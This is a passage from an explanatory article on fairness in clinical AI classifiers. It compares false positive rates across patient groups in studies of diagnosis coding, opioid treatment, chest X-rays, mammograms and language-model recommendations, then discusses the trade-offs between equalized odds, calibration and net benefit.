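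The racial groups may also have had different mixes of illnesses. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the notes with one code and 50% of the notes with another, whatever the patient's race. If 80% of one group's diagnoses are the first code and 20% the second, its overall TPR is 82%. In a group with the opposite mix, the TPR is 58%. The gap is 24 points, about the size that Ramesh and colleagues found, even though the classifier finds each code equally often in both groups. If differential privacy lowered the TPR for the second code, the gap would widen, even if each code's TPR remained equal across races.

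The TPR and FPR for each code in each racial group would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers published no rates for individual groups, so a reader can't tell which group had the most missed codes or whether it was the same group for all four classifiers. The paper lists ten categories of race and ethnicity but includes only those with more than 100 test notes, and it doesn't identify which categories qualified. It also doesn't explain how the researchers combined the ten codes into one rate.

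The published margins of error measure variation across three training runs and don't account for the sampling error in a small group. The fairness figures for the real notes have a margin of zero, although F1 varied between runs, so those figures may come from a single run.

The classifier only had to label illnesses that a clinician had already written about in the note, so a missed code doesn't mean that a patient went without a diagnosis, though it could distort research or hospital statistics. A wrong code doesn't lead directly to a biopsy, either. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the measures behave than of how much harm a medical classifier does.

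### Predicting who will leave addiction treatment

FPR gaps were far larger in the four kinds of model that Wang and colleagues trained to predict which patients would drop out of opioid treatment. The data were American records of 366,825 courses of outpatient treatment that ended between 2015 and 2019. In all four kinds of model, the FPR was 25 to 30 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the TPR was 22 to 25 points higher.

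The paper gives both the difference and the ratio between the groups' rates, and from these it is possible to estimate the rates themselves. For the most accurate of the four models, they were roughly as follows:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped out, according to the records | 60% | 53% |
| TPR | 79% | 56% |
| FPR | 57% | 30% |
| Flagged by the model | 70% | 44% |
| PPV | 68% | 68% |

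Recorded dropout rates differed by seven points between the two racial groups, but the model's flag rates differed by 26 points. The model flagged more than half of the Black patients who didn't drop out. Yet its flags were correct equally often in both groups, so a clinic that checked only the PPV would see no racial difference.

The model's AUC was 0.69, and its TPR exceeded its FPR by only 22 percentage points for Black patients and 26 for white patients. It ranked patients about equally badly in both groups but flagged Black patients much more readily.

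Some of the false positives were people who did leave treatment. Wang and colleagues counted only certain departures as dropping out, such as when a patient stopped coming for unknown reasons. Patients who went to jail, died, or had to leave for breaking the rules counted as negatives. If the model flagged a man who was then jailed, the flag was a false positive, although he might have benefited from support. If this happened more often to patients of one race, it would raise that group's FPR.

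When the researchers trained versions of the model without the patients' demographic details, including race, overall accuracy hardly changed, but the gaps between groups remained. Other information can stand in for race. Among the patients whom the most accurate model wrongly flagged, 84% of Black patients and 73% of white patients were unemployed, and 30% of Black patients and 6% of white patients were 55 or older.

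The gaps in TPR and FPR were smaller between Hispanic and non-Hispanic patients (11 to 19 points) and between age groups (7 to 18 points) than between racial groups. The gaps between men and women were under three points.

Wang and colleagues also predicted which patients would stay in treatment for more than 180 days. The FPR was 33 to 46 points higher for patients aged 55 or older than for the younger groups. Half of the older patients' recorded treatment courses lasted that long, compared with 35% to 38% in the younger groups.

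A false positive here means that the model predicted a patient would stay, but the patient left. If a clinic used the prediction to decide who could manage without extra support, it would neglect someone who needed it, so the harm to the patient is closer to that of a missed diagnosis than a false alarm.

The FPR for long stays was also 13 to 15 points higher for Black patients than for white patients. A patient can stay for a year and then drop out, so the models could overestimate both dropout and long stays in the same group. Both outcomes were more common among Black patients in the records. The researchers repeated the analysis with records from 2020 to 2023 and found similar patterns.

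### Chest X-rays

In tests on chest X-rays, the patient groups with the most missed disease had the fewest false alarms. Yang and colleagues tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports instead of disease labels. Their largest dataset had 357,167 images from Boston. The model wrongly classified ill patients as healthy more often if they were women, Black, or aged 18 to 40. Among women, this error was about 20 percentage points more common at ages 18 to 40 than above 80.

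Overdiagnosis, the share of healthy patients whom the model classified as ill, had the opposite pattern, so men and older patients tended to get more false alarms. The researchers found the same inverse relationship in subgroups that combined two attributes and in other X-ray collections.

The pattern resembles that of the opioid models, in which the group with more false positives also had more true positives. It can arise when a classifier uses one threshold for everybody but tends to give one group higher scores. The classifier then catches more disease in that group but also raises more false alarms. A classifier that is worse at reading one group's X-rays would instead produce both more false positives and more false negatives for that group. Comparing only TPRs would make higher scores look like a pure advantage for the group that has them.

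Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. For three findings, including fluid around the lungs, the model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did. In the researchers' test on Spanish X-rays, the rate of missed findings differed by more than five points between men and women for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between young and very old patients for 45 of the 48. Neither test covers false alarms, so the FPR gaps could be large or small.

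The model could detect demographic details without being given them. A simple program identified Black patients from CheXzero's internal representation of an X-ray with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did barely better than chance at identifying race. As with the opioid models, withholding a patient's race from the software would therefore not guarantee that race had no effect, although this result doesn't prove that the model used race in its diagnoses.

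### Mammograms

In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on negative three-dimensional mammograms from 4,855 women. HealthDay (2024) reports that every woman had two years of follow-up without a diagnosis of cancer or atypia (abnormal cells), so any suspicious score was a false positive.

Diagnostic Imaging's *Study of Mammography AI Software Notes 50 Percent Higher Likelihood* reports that false positives were 50% more likely for Black women. This relative figure doesn't give the gap in percentage points. The sample included no cancers, so it has no true positive rate. The study can therefore test the program for predictive equality but can't show whether it satisfies equalized odds.

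The largest reported difference is harder to interpret. Women aged 61 to 70 were more than three times as likely as women aged 51 to 60 to have a false-positive "risk score". The score estimates the chance of developing cancer, which rises with age. If the program correctly gives 100 women a risk of 2%, about 98 of them will stay healthy, and it would be strange to call their scores mistakes. The term "false positive" is more useful if it covers only high scores that someone acts on, for example by ordering another scan.

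In comments published by the Radiological Society of North America, Nguyen advised hospitals to ask vendors about the ages and ethnicities in their training data. Hospitals should also ask for the FPR in each group at the threshold they will use, because diverse training data may help to equalize the rates but doesn't guarantee it.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* includes a table of counts from which false positive rates can be calculated for patients who had had breast surgery and for those who had only a biopsy clip, a tiny marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample. All the exams in the table were of patients without cancer, so an elevated AI score is a false positive.

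| | White patients | Other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous surgery | 129 of 1,996 exams (6.5%) | 73 of 847 (8.6%) | 2.2 points |
| Biopsy clip only | 101 of 1,660 exams (6.1%) | 91 of 926 (9.8%) | 3.7 points |

FPED was 0.02 after surgery and 0.04 with a clip, well within the tolerance of 0.1 that some studies use. But the other patients' risk of a false positive was a third higher after surgery and about 60% higher with a clip, similar to the 50% in the earlier study.

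These rates don't adjust for age. In both groups, patients with false positives were on average about four years older than those the program correctly cleared, so an age difference between white and other patients could hide or explain part of the racial gap. The patients with clips also deserve attention because many of them presumably had a biopsy that found no cancer, and another false positive would add to that burden.

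*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, another mammography study, tested a model that classifies small regions of a mammogram. After adjustment for other characteristics, breast density predicted false positives, but race and age no longer did. The relative risk of a false positive was 1.9 for the second-densest of four categories and 2.5 for the densest.

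This result helps explain false positives, but it doesn't show that the groups' FPRs were equal. Suppose the FPR is 5% for breasts with low density and 10% for dense ones, regardless of race. If 30% of the women in one group and 70% in another have dense breasts, the groups' FPRs are 6.5% and 8.5%. Adjusting for density would show no effect of race, yet women in the second group would still get more false positives. Equalized odds compares the unadjusted rates. The adjusted comparison is more useful to a developer because it shows that the program needs to get better at reading dense breasts.

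### Language models and mental health assessments

A language model can produce a false positive by recommending care that the patient doesn't need. Omar and colleagues tested this in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025). According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds but the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations.

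The models recommended mental health assessments roughly six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They also more often directed some groups, including patients described in the case as Black or unhoused, toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments.

These figures are differences in how often the models recommended something, which is not the same as a difference in FPR. But the design makes it possible to relate the two. Since the clinical details are identical, the share of cases that call for an assessment, *p*, is the same for every background, and

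$$\text{gap in recommendations} = p \times \text{gap in TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{gap in FPR}$$

If few cases call for an assessment, nearly all of the gap between groups in how often the models recommend one must come from false positives. Suppose 5% of cases in each group call for an assessment and the models always recommend it in those cases. If they recommend an assessment for 10% of one group and 20% of another, the false positive rates are about 5% and 16%.

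One objection is that a patient's background can be clinically relevant. A doctor might reasonably ask an unhoused patient with a sore throat about depression, and then *p* would vary with background. But *AI health literacy* reports that clinical reasoning and guidelines didn't support the differences Omar and colleagues found. In any case, a sixfold difference would be hard to justify this way, though a small one might not be.

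The differences were smaller in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, which collected 136,000 responses from ten language models about patients with digestive complaints. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 1.5 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control groups, 1.6 times for Black unhoused patients, and 1.5 times for patients with low incomes or no job. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of the control patients, odds 1.5 times as high would mean recommending one for 27% of the comparison group.

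The gap between a sixfold difference and a difference of a few percentage points may come from the cases, the models or how the researchers expressed the result. Digestive complaints might lead a model to suggest a mental health assessment fairly often for any patient, because stress can make them worse, and a rate that is already high can't increase sixfold. Neither experiment shows how many patients would have an assessment, since a doctor could ignore the recommendation.

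### Who gets more false positives

No single group gets more false positives than the others from every classifier. The table includes DAIRET, the retinal program in Lodi. It does not show differences in missed disease.

| Task | More false positives for | Little or no gap by |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | no group by a wide margin | race, sex |
| Predicting dropout from opioid treatment | Black patients | sex |
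| Predicting a long stay in opioid treatment | older patients, Black patients | sex |
| Finding disease on chest X-rays | older patients, men | |
| Finding cancer on mammograms | Black women, older women | race and age after adjustment, in one study |
| Recommending mental health assessments | LGBTQIA+, unhoused and low-income patients | |
| Finding retinal damage | women, people with type 1 diabetes | |

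Black patients got more false positives from the opioid models and the mammography software, but the chest X-ray model more often missed their disease. Older people had higher rates in several tasks. Sex made little difference in the models that used notes or treatment records, but it mattered in those that used X-rays or retinal photographs. This may be because men's and women's bodies look different in images, although two imaging programs are not much evidence.

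In several of these tasks, the outcome is also more common in the groups with more false positives. Black patients dropped out of opioid treatment more often, older patients stayed longer, and breast cancer becomes more common with age. A model that learns these differences tends to give higher scores to everyone in these groups, including people who never have the outcome.

This can't be the whole explanation. In Lodi, reflections of light in healthy young eyes caused some of the false positives, and better photographs might prevent them. In the experiments with language models, the clinical details were the same for everyone, so the models must have responded to the description of the patient's background. A developer who finds a gap in the FPR needs to know which of these causes is responsible, because each needs a different fix. A new threshold, for example, would not remove the reflections.

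## Equal error rates when a disease is more common in one group

Heart disease, diabetes and many cancers are more common in some groups than in others. For these diseases, a classifier with equal error rates across groups usually has a lower positive predictive value (PPV) in the group with less disease, so a positive result is less likely to be correct in that group. If a developer makes the PPVs equal instead, the error rates become unequal.

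This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. Journalists at ProPublica accurately reported a racial gap in its FPR, and the company that sells it answered, also accurately, that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

In a group with prevalence *p*, true positives make up *p* × TPR of all patients and false positives make up (1 − *p*) × FPR. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of false positives for each true positive, which also equals (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Solving for the FPR gives

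$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper about scores like COMPAS. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different prevalence, the first factor differs between them, so their FPRs must differ too. The exceptions are a classifier that never flags a healthy person, which has an FPR of zero in both groups, and one that never flags an ill person.

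Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% in two groups of 1,000 people. The condition affects 20% of the first group and 5% of the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 50 |
| Healthy | 800 | 950 |
| True positives | 160 | 40 |
| False positives | 80 | 95 |
| PPV | 67% | 30% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds, but two in three flagged patients in group 1 are ill, compared with fewer than one in three in group 2. To reach a PPV of 67% in group 2 while still finding 80% of ill patients, the classifier could make only 20 false positives in that group instead of 95, an FPR of 2.1%. A healthy person in group 1 would then be almost five times as likely to get a false alarm as one in group 2. Raising group 2's threshold alone wouldn't achieve this, because it would also lower the TPR. The classifier would have to get better at telling ill from healthy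 patients in that group.

The identity can also be used to calculate how much of an observed FPR gap is due to prevalence. In the most accurate opioid-treatment model that Wang and colleagues trained, the PPV was 68% for both Black and white patients, but the FPR was about 57% for Black patients and 30% for white patients. Recorded dropout was 60% and 53%, respectively. If the TPRs had also been equal, that difference in dropout would have raised an FPR of 30% only to about 40%. The rest of the gap corresponds to the model's higher TPR for Black patients (79% against 56%), so the difference in prevalence doesn't justify the whole gap.

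### Risk scores and calibration

Many medical models produce a risk score, and a doctor makes the decision. A risk score is calibrated if about 10% of patients with a score of 10% have or later develop the condition, about 20% of those with a score of 20% do, and so on. Calibration within groups means this is true for each group separately, so a score of 10% means the same for a man as for a woman.

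In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related theorem about three conditions: calibration within groups, the same average score for ill people in each group, and the same average score for healthy people in each group. A score can meet all three only if prevalence is the same in each group or the score predicts perfectly. They also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

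The main step is short. Let *y* be the average score of the ill people in a group and *x* the average score of the healthy ones. If the score is calibrated, the average over the whole group equals the prevalence:

$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

If ill people have an average score of 50% in both groups, healthy people average 12.5% in the group where the prevalence is 20% and 2.6% in the group where it is 5%. Both averages can match across the groups only if prediction is perfect, with ill people scoring 100% and healthy people scoring 0%.

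A single treatment threshold turns this difference in scores into a difference in error rates. Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 30% and 5%, and doctors treat everyone with a risk of at least 20%.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 30% risk | 600 | 200 |
| Patients with a 5% risk | 400 | 800 |
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 53% | 16% |

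The false positive rate is more than three times as high in group 1, even though doctors treat people with the same risk the same way in both groups. To equalize the rates, they would have to leave some people in group 1 with a 30% risk untreated, or treat some people in group 2 with a 5% risk.

### Equalized odds and the statin guidelines

American guidelines on preventing heart disease use thresholds in this way. They recommend that doctors consider a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for people whose risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin for those above 20%. The thresholds come from trials and mark the risks above which the expected benefit outweighs the side effects.

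Foryciarz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating algorithmic fairness in the presence of clinical guidelines*, examined what equalized odds would do to decisions at these thresholds. Their data came from six long-running American studies, with 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 who had no history of heart disease and weren't taking statins. They built three versions of a risk score:

- The ordinary version predicted risk from age, sex, race, cholesterol, blood pressure and a few other facts.
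- The recalibrated version adjusted those predictions separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men.
- The equalized-odds version carried a penalty during training for differences between these four groups in FPR and FNR at the two thresholds.

The researchers then compared each score with the share of people who actually had a heart attack or stroke.

| Version | Observed risk at a score of 7.5% | Observed risk at a score of 20% |
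|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated | 7.6% | 20% |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

The penalty brought the error rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four groups' FPRs fell from 9.4 percentage points to 5.4. But a doctor who followed the guidelines with this version of the model would consider statins for people whose real risk was about 4%, and would not recommend the high-intensity drug until the real risk was about 44%. The model still ranked patients almost as well as before (an AUC of 0.822, against 0.827), so the main harm was that its scores no longer matched patients' real risk.

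Recalibration had the opposite effect on error rates. The standard deviation of the FNRs at the 7.5% threshold rose from 2.0 to 3.8 points, and both error rates became more uneven at the 20% threshold. Recalibration also did not always improve calibration. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the observed risk was about 17% before recalibration and about 27% after.

That last result is uncertain, because the researchers had only 2,562 people for recalibration and as many for testing, and few of them had high scores. They also tried only one way of imposing equalized odds. Other models may therefore have larger or smaller errors than those in the table. The sample doesn't affect their broader point, which follows from arithmetic, that unequal error rates are to be expected when the same treatment threshold is used for everyone.

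*Algorithmic Fairness of QPrediction Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction Models* reports fairly consistent calibration across groups for two British risk scores, QRISK3 for heart disease and QDiabetes. For QRISK3, however, the FNR and FPR differed by ethnicity, education, income and local deprivation.

### Is a higher false positive rate unfair?

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argued that unequal FPRs are not unfair in themselves. His main example is a teacher who marks the papers of two classes. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in the second, of which 4 are wrong. Her Bs are therefore right 80% of the time in both classes, but the FPR, the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, is 10% in the first class and 40% in the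 second.

A student in the second class whose A paper got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long thinks it would be wrong for him to add that the marking was unfair to his class, because he would have faced the same risk in the other one. The argument has three premises:

1. A higher FPR in a group gives its members no reason to wish that they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain of unfair treatment because of it.
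3. If nobody can complain of unfair treatment, the inequality isn't enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first premise holds only if the classifier is equally informative about both groups. In the classroom example, A papers in the second class must look more like B papers than A papers in the first class do. If the teacher were equally likely to misread any A paper, the FPRs would be equal, but the reliability of her Bs would differ between the classes. Similarly, healthy people in a high-risk group often resemble ill people, for example because they are older or have higher blood pressure, so the premise is plausible for them.

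It fails if the classifier has worse information about one group. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors treat anyone with a score of 15% or more. In the first group, half of the patients have a score of 38% and half have a score of 2%. In the second, everyone has a score of 20%. Both sets of scores are calibrated, but the FPR is 39% in the first group and 100% in the second. A healthy person in the second group has good reason to want the classifier to have information as good as it has about the first. Long accepts that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate, but comparing FPRs would reveal this problem and checking calibration wouldn't.

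The second premise holds only if a false positive harms nobody except the person who gets it, and the harm doesn't depend on how many other false positives there are. These conditions often fail in medicine. For example, false alarms can lead clinicians to ignore alerts about a whole group. Long would accept a higher threshold for a group if each false positive did more harm there because the group already had many, but he would base the threshold on that harm and wouldn't aim for equal rates.

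The third premise concerns only the procedure. A group may have more disease because its members live with polluted air or can't afford care, and it may then get more false alarms. Someone could reasonably call that result unjust even if every doctor applied the same threshold. Equal FPRs would still be a strange remedy if the flag leads to useful treatment, because doctors would have to leave some people in that group untreated while treating people at the same risk in other groups.

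Long imagines a program that uses COMPAS to give cash to people with a high risk of rearrest. To equalize the FPRs, the program would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants, and so turn away some who had the same risk as white defendants who got the money. The same problem could arise with places on a diabetes prevention course. Type 2 diabetes is several times as common in British minority ethnic communities as in the white population, so equal FPRs would probably mean refusing places to some Asian patients while giving them to white patients with the same risk.

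This objection is convincing when the flag brings a benefit. It is weaker when the flag leads to a biopsy, because a higher threshold would then spare healthy people a procedure, though it would also miss more cancers. Long also overstates when he writes that the group with more disease must have the higher FPR under a single threshold. This is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. If everyone in that group had a risk of 19%, a threshold of 20% would flag none of them, so the group's FPR would be zero.

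Hedden (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, using an example about coins. People in two rooms hold coins with known chances of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It uses all the available information and treats everyone alike, so Hedden considered it perfectly fair. Suppose the first room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, and the second has ten with a 60% chance and ten with a 40% chance. On average, half of the coins land heads in each room, but the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% of those that land tails in the second. Hedden concluded that, of the statistical criteria he examined, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

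The example works only if nobody can learn more about a coin before it lands. That is partly true of a heart attack in the next ten years, which nobody can foresee with certainty. It is less true of a diagnosis, because a woman either has breast cancer or doesn't when she has her mammogram, and a score of 60% reflects the limits of the image and the software. If the second room stands for women with dense breasts, a hospital could offer them another kind of scan. Hedden's argument is a good reason not to equalize FPRs by moving thresholds, but it doesn't justify ignoring the gap between groups.

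The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defended comparing errors between groups in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argued that equal accuracy of scores matters for what to believe about a person, whereas fairness mostly concerns how to treat that person. She therefore looked at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If this ratio differs between groups, the procedure's designers may be giving more weight to one group's interests than to another's. Hellman considers such a difference a reason to suspect unfairness, but not proof.

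Her argument depends on the ratio of false positives to missed cases reflecting how somebody weighed the two errors, but prevalence can change the ratio even when the weighing stays the same. In the example with risks of 30% and 5%, doctors used one threshold for everybody. They treated 420 healthy people and missed 20 ill ones in group 1, a ratio of 21 to 1, while the ratio in group 2 was 3.5 to 1. Equalized odds doesn't make the ratios equal either. In the first example, the classifier with equal error rates made two false positives for each missed case in group 1 and 9.5 in group 2.

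Belief and action are also harder to separate in medicine, where a doctor following a guideline can prescribe a drug directly on the basis of a belief about risk. But a difference in error rates is still worth investigating.

### Net benefit

Neither the error rates nor the PPV measures how much good a classifier does. Net benefit combines true and false positives into one number by giving false positives a weight. The weight comes from the treatment threshold *t*, the risk at which the expected good of treating a patient equals the expected harm. If *t* is 20%, then out of five patients with exactly that risk, one is ill and gains from treatment while four are healthy and suffer only its harms. For these to balance, one needless treatment must do a quarter as much harm as one needed treatment does good. In general the weight is *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), and

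$$\text{net benefit} = p \times \text{TPR} - (1-p) \times \text{FPR} \times \frac{t}{1-t}$$

For the two groups with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10%, the results at a treatment threshold of 20% are:

| | True positives per patient | False positives per patient × 0.25 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (20% ill) | 0.160 | 0.020 | 0.140 |
| Group 2 (5% ill) | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.016 |

In group 1, the classifier's net benefit is the same as finding 14 ill people per 100 patients with no false positives. In group 2, it is the same as finding 1.6 per 100 with no false positives. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

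Doctors would want a higher threshold for a more harmful treatment. At a threshold of 30%, the net benefit is still 0.126 in group 1 but slightly below zero in group 2, so the classifier does more harm than good in group 2 even though it satisfies equalized odds. Net benefit is negative whenever the treatment threshold is higher than the PPV, because too few of the flagged patients have the disease to justify treating them all.

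This comparison somewhat understates the classifier's performance in group 2, which has less disease to find. A perfect classifier would have a net benefit of 0.20 in group 1 and 0.05 in group 2. This classifier achieves 70% of that maximum in group 1 and about a third in group 2. If its PPV in group 2 were also 67%, with the same TPR, it would achieve 70% in both groups.

### Net benefit after a fairness penalty

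Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, tested whether training a model for fairness gives any group more net benefit. They used American insurance records of 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 to predict heart attack and stroke over ten years, with the aim of guiding statin prescriptions. The estimated ten-year incidence of these events ranged from 8.3% for Asian patients to 13.6% for Black patients.

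Without a penalty for violating equalized odds, the TPR and FPR were both highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients, in line with incidence. The researchers then trained models with five strengths of this penalty.

The weakest penalties made little difference to net benefit and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had somewhat overestimated everyone's risk. The strongest penalties nearly equalized the error rates but pushed all the scores toward the average incidence, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group, including those one might have expected the penalty to help.

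Most of this loss came from the distorted scores. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for this, they recovered most of the net benefit, but the error rates became at least as unequal as in the ordinary model. After the same correction, no version with a penalty gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that assessments based on equalized odds are likely to mislead in healthcare, and that developers should aim for a calibrated model that predicts well in each group.

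The researchers stated that their conclusion depends on several assumptions. The recorded outcomes must be equally accurate for every group, and doctors must be free to treat everyone above the threshold. A clinic with only 100 places may have to use a threshold well above the best one, and some groups can then lose more than others even if the score is calibrated. The researchers also assumed that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, and does the same harm to everyone. A group that suffers more from side effects should have a higher treatment threshold.

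The data were also incomplete for 82% of the patients, whose records ended before ten years had passed and showed no heart attack or stroke. The researchers therefore had to give extra weight to the patients whose outcomes they knew. This works only if the missing outcomes resemble the known ones among similar patients.

### Comparing benefit between groups

Net benefit is awkward for comparing groups, because treating nobody scores zero in every group. That policy is plainly worse for a group with a lot of disease than for one with little. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, a project by researchers in Manchester, London and Cambridge, therefore added the healthy share of the group:

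$$\text{subgroup net benefit} = 1 - p + \lambda \times \text{net benefit}$$

λ is the share of the harm from the disease that treatment prevents. The result is 1 for a group with no disease and 0 for a group in which everyone is ill and nobody gets treatment. If treatment prevents half of the harm, group 1 in the earlier example has a value of 0.870 and the other group has a value of 0.958. Group 1 gains far more from the classifier but is still worse off.

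The researchers tried the measure on a model that selects people for a diabetes prevention course. They used data from 477,558 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Their calculation used a treatment threshold of 15% and a course that prevents 58% of cases. The table gives each subgroup's net benefit per 10,000 people.

| | Nobody takes the course | The model selects people | Gain |
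|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people shrank by 48, or about a tenth. A version of the model without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk, and their gain was smaller by 32 per 10,000. Equalized odds would not necessarily favor the better version, which includes ethnicity, because a group with more diabetes tends to have a higher false positive rate when its risks are estimated correctly.

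Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also tested a policy of sending a random 5% of people on the course. Everyone has the same chance of selection, so the error rates are equal by design. The gap between white and Asian people shrank by 25, but both groups ended up worse off than if nobody had taken the course. Researchers call this levelling down, and it is a risk with any measure based only on the gap, including one that uses net benefit.

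The gains were much smaller in a second test, on lung cancer screening. The most deprived fifth of the population gained 5.0 per 10,000 and the next fifth 2.1, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off fifths fell from 42 to 38. Again, a model with a single threshold gave the largest gain to the group with the most disease.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers routinely report subgroup net benefit. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness measures for their 2026 review in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Only 19 were designed for healthcare, and subgroup net benefit was the only one of the 63 that measured clinical usefulness.

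*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the review, describes measures of usefulness as arguably the most important kind for a model in clinical use. It also recommends plotting calibration and net benefit for each group, and ensuring that a model is good enough for everyone instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. The last recommendation would rule out levelling down, though someone must still decide what counts as good enough. The reviewers cautioned that subgroup net benefit needs more testing.

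### The case for still reporting error rates

Net benefit has a serious drawback for anyone concerned about false positives, because a gain for ill patients can hide a loss for healthy ones. In group 1, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% has a net benefit of 0.140, as does one with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. The second classifier finds 20 more ill people per 1,000 patients but wrongly flags 80 more healthy ones. If two hospitals each used one of these classifiers, their net benefit would be the same, although healthy patients at the second would get twice as many false alarms.

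The weight is also a problem because a treatment threshold of 20% reflects somebody's judgment about how bad a needless treatment is, and patients may disagree. They can apply their own judgment only if they know the TPR and FPR. Markus (2025) compared both rates between women and men across a range of thresholds, which avoids relying on a single threshold.

*Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), a paper on predicting how long patients survive, argues that criteria like equalized odds are preferable to calibration-based ones in clinical settings because they are easier to act on. That may be true when a hospital finds a fault it can fix, such as poor photographs of one group's eyes, but it is doubtful when the gap comes from prevalence. Foryciarz and colleagues and Pfohl and colleagues both found that forcing the groups' error rates to match made the scores worse.

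Long objects to treating a gap in FPRs as an injustice in itself, but his argument is compatible with reporting the gap. He writes that unequal FPRs can be evidence of miscalibration or of unequal base rates, and that either may point to an underlying injustice.

Research on fairness in clinical AI focuses mostly on error rates. The 2024 review *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* counted 184 uses of measures that compare a model's performance between groups, such as its accuracy, TPR or FPR, but only nine assessments that considered calibration. Outside fairness research, papers on clinical models often report neither. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that none of 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19 evaluated a fairness measure.

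Much of the disagreement would matter less if developers published the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each group. From these counts, readers can calculate the prevalence, the error rates, the PPV, and the net benefit for any weight they think is right. They can't calculate calibration, because it depends on the scores themselves, but developers could show it by plotting predicted against observed risk for each group.

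## When the recorded diagnosis is wrong or the group is small

Equalized odds and false positive equality difference both treat the recorded diagnosis as the truth, so a correct flag counts as a false positive if doctors missed the patient's illness. When doctors miss more disease in one group than in another, the measured false positive rates can differ even if the classifier works equally well for both. Chance can also produce a gap if a group has few patients.

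### Correct flags that count as errors

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, but doctors have diagnosed only 60 of them. A classifier flags 80% of the ill patients, diagnosed or not, and 10% of the healthy ones.

| | In fact | According to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 100 | 60 |
| Healthy | 900 | 940 |
| Ill and flagged | 80 | 48 |
| Healthy and flagged | 90 | 122 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 13% |

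The 32 undiagnosed patients whom the classifier flagged count as false positives, which raises the measured FPR to 13%. Those flags are arguably its most useful, since doctors diagnosed the other 48 patients without the classifier.

The same classifier would have a measured FPR of 10% in a second group where doctors diagnosed everyone who was ill, so it would seem to flag the first group too readily. If a developer raised the first group's threshold until its measured FPR was also 10%, and the classifier then flagged 70% of the ill, it would miss 30 ill people instead of 20. Doctors had already missed four of the additional ten. The first group's true FPR would fall to 7.3% while the second group's stayed at 10%, so the groups would have equal measured FPRs but unequal true FPRs.

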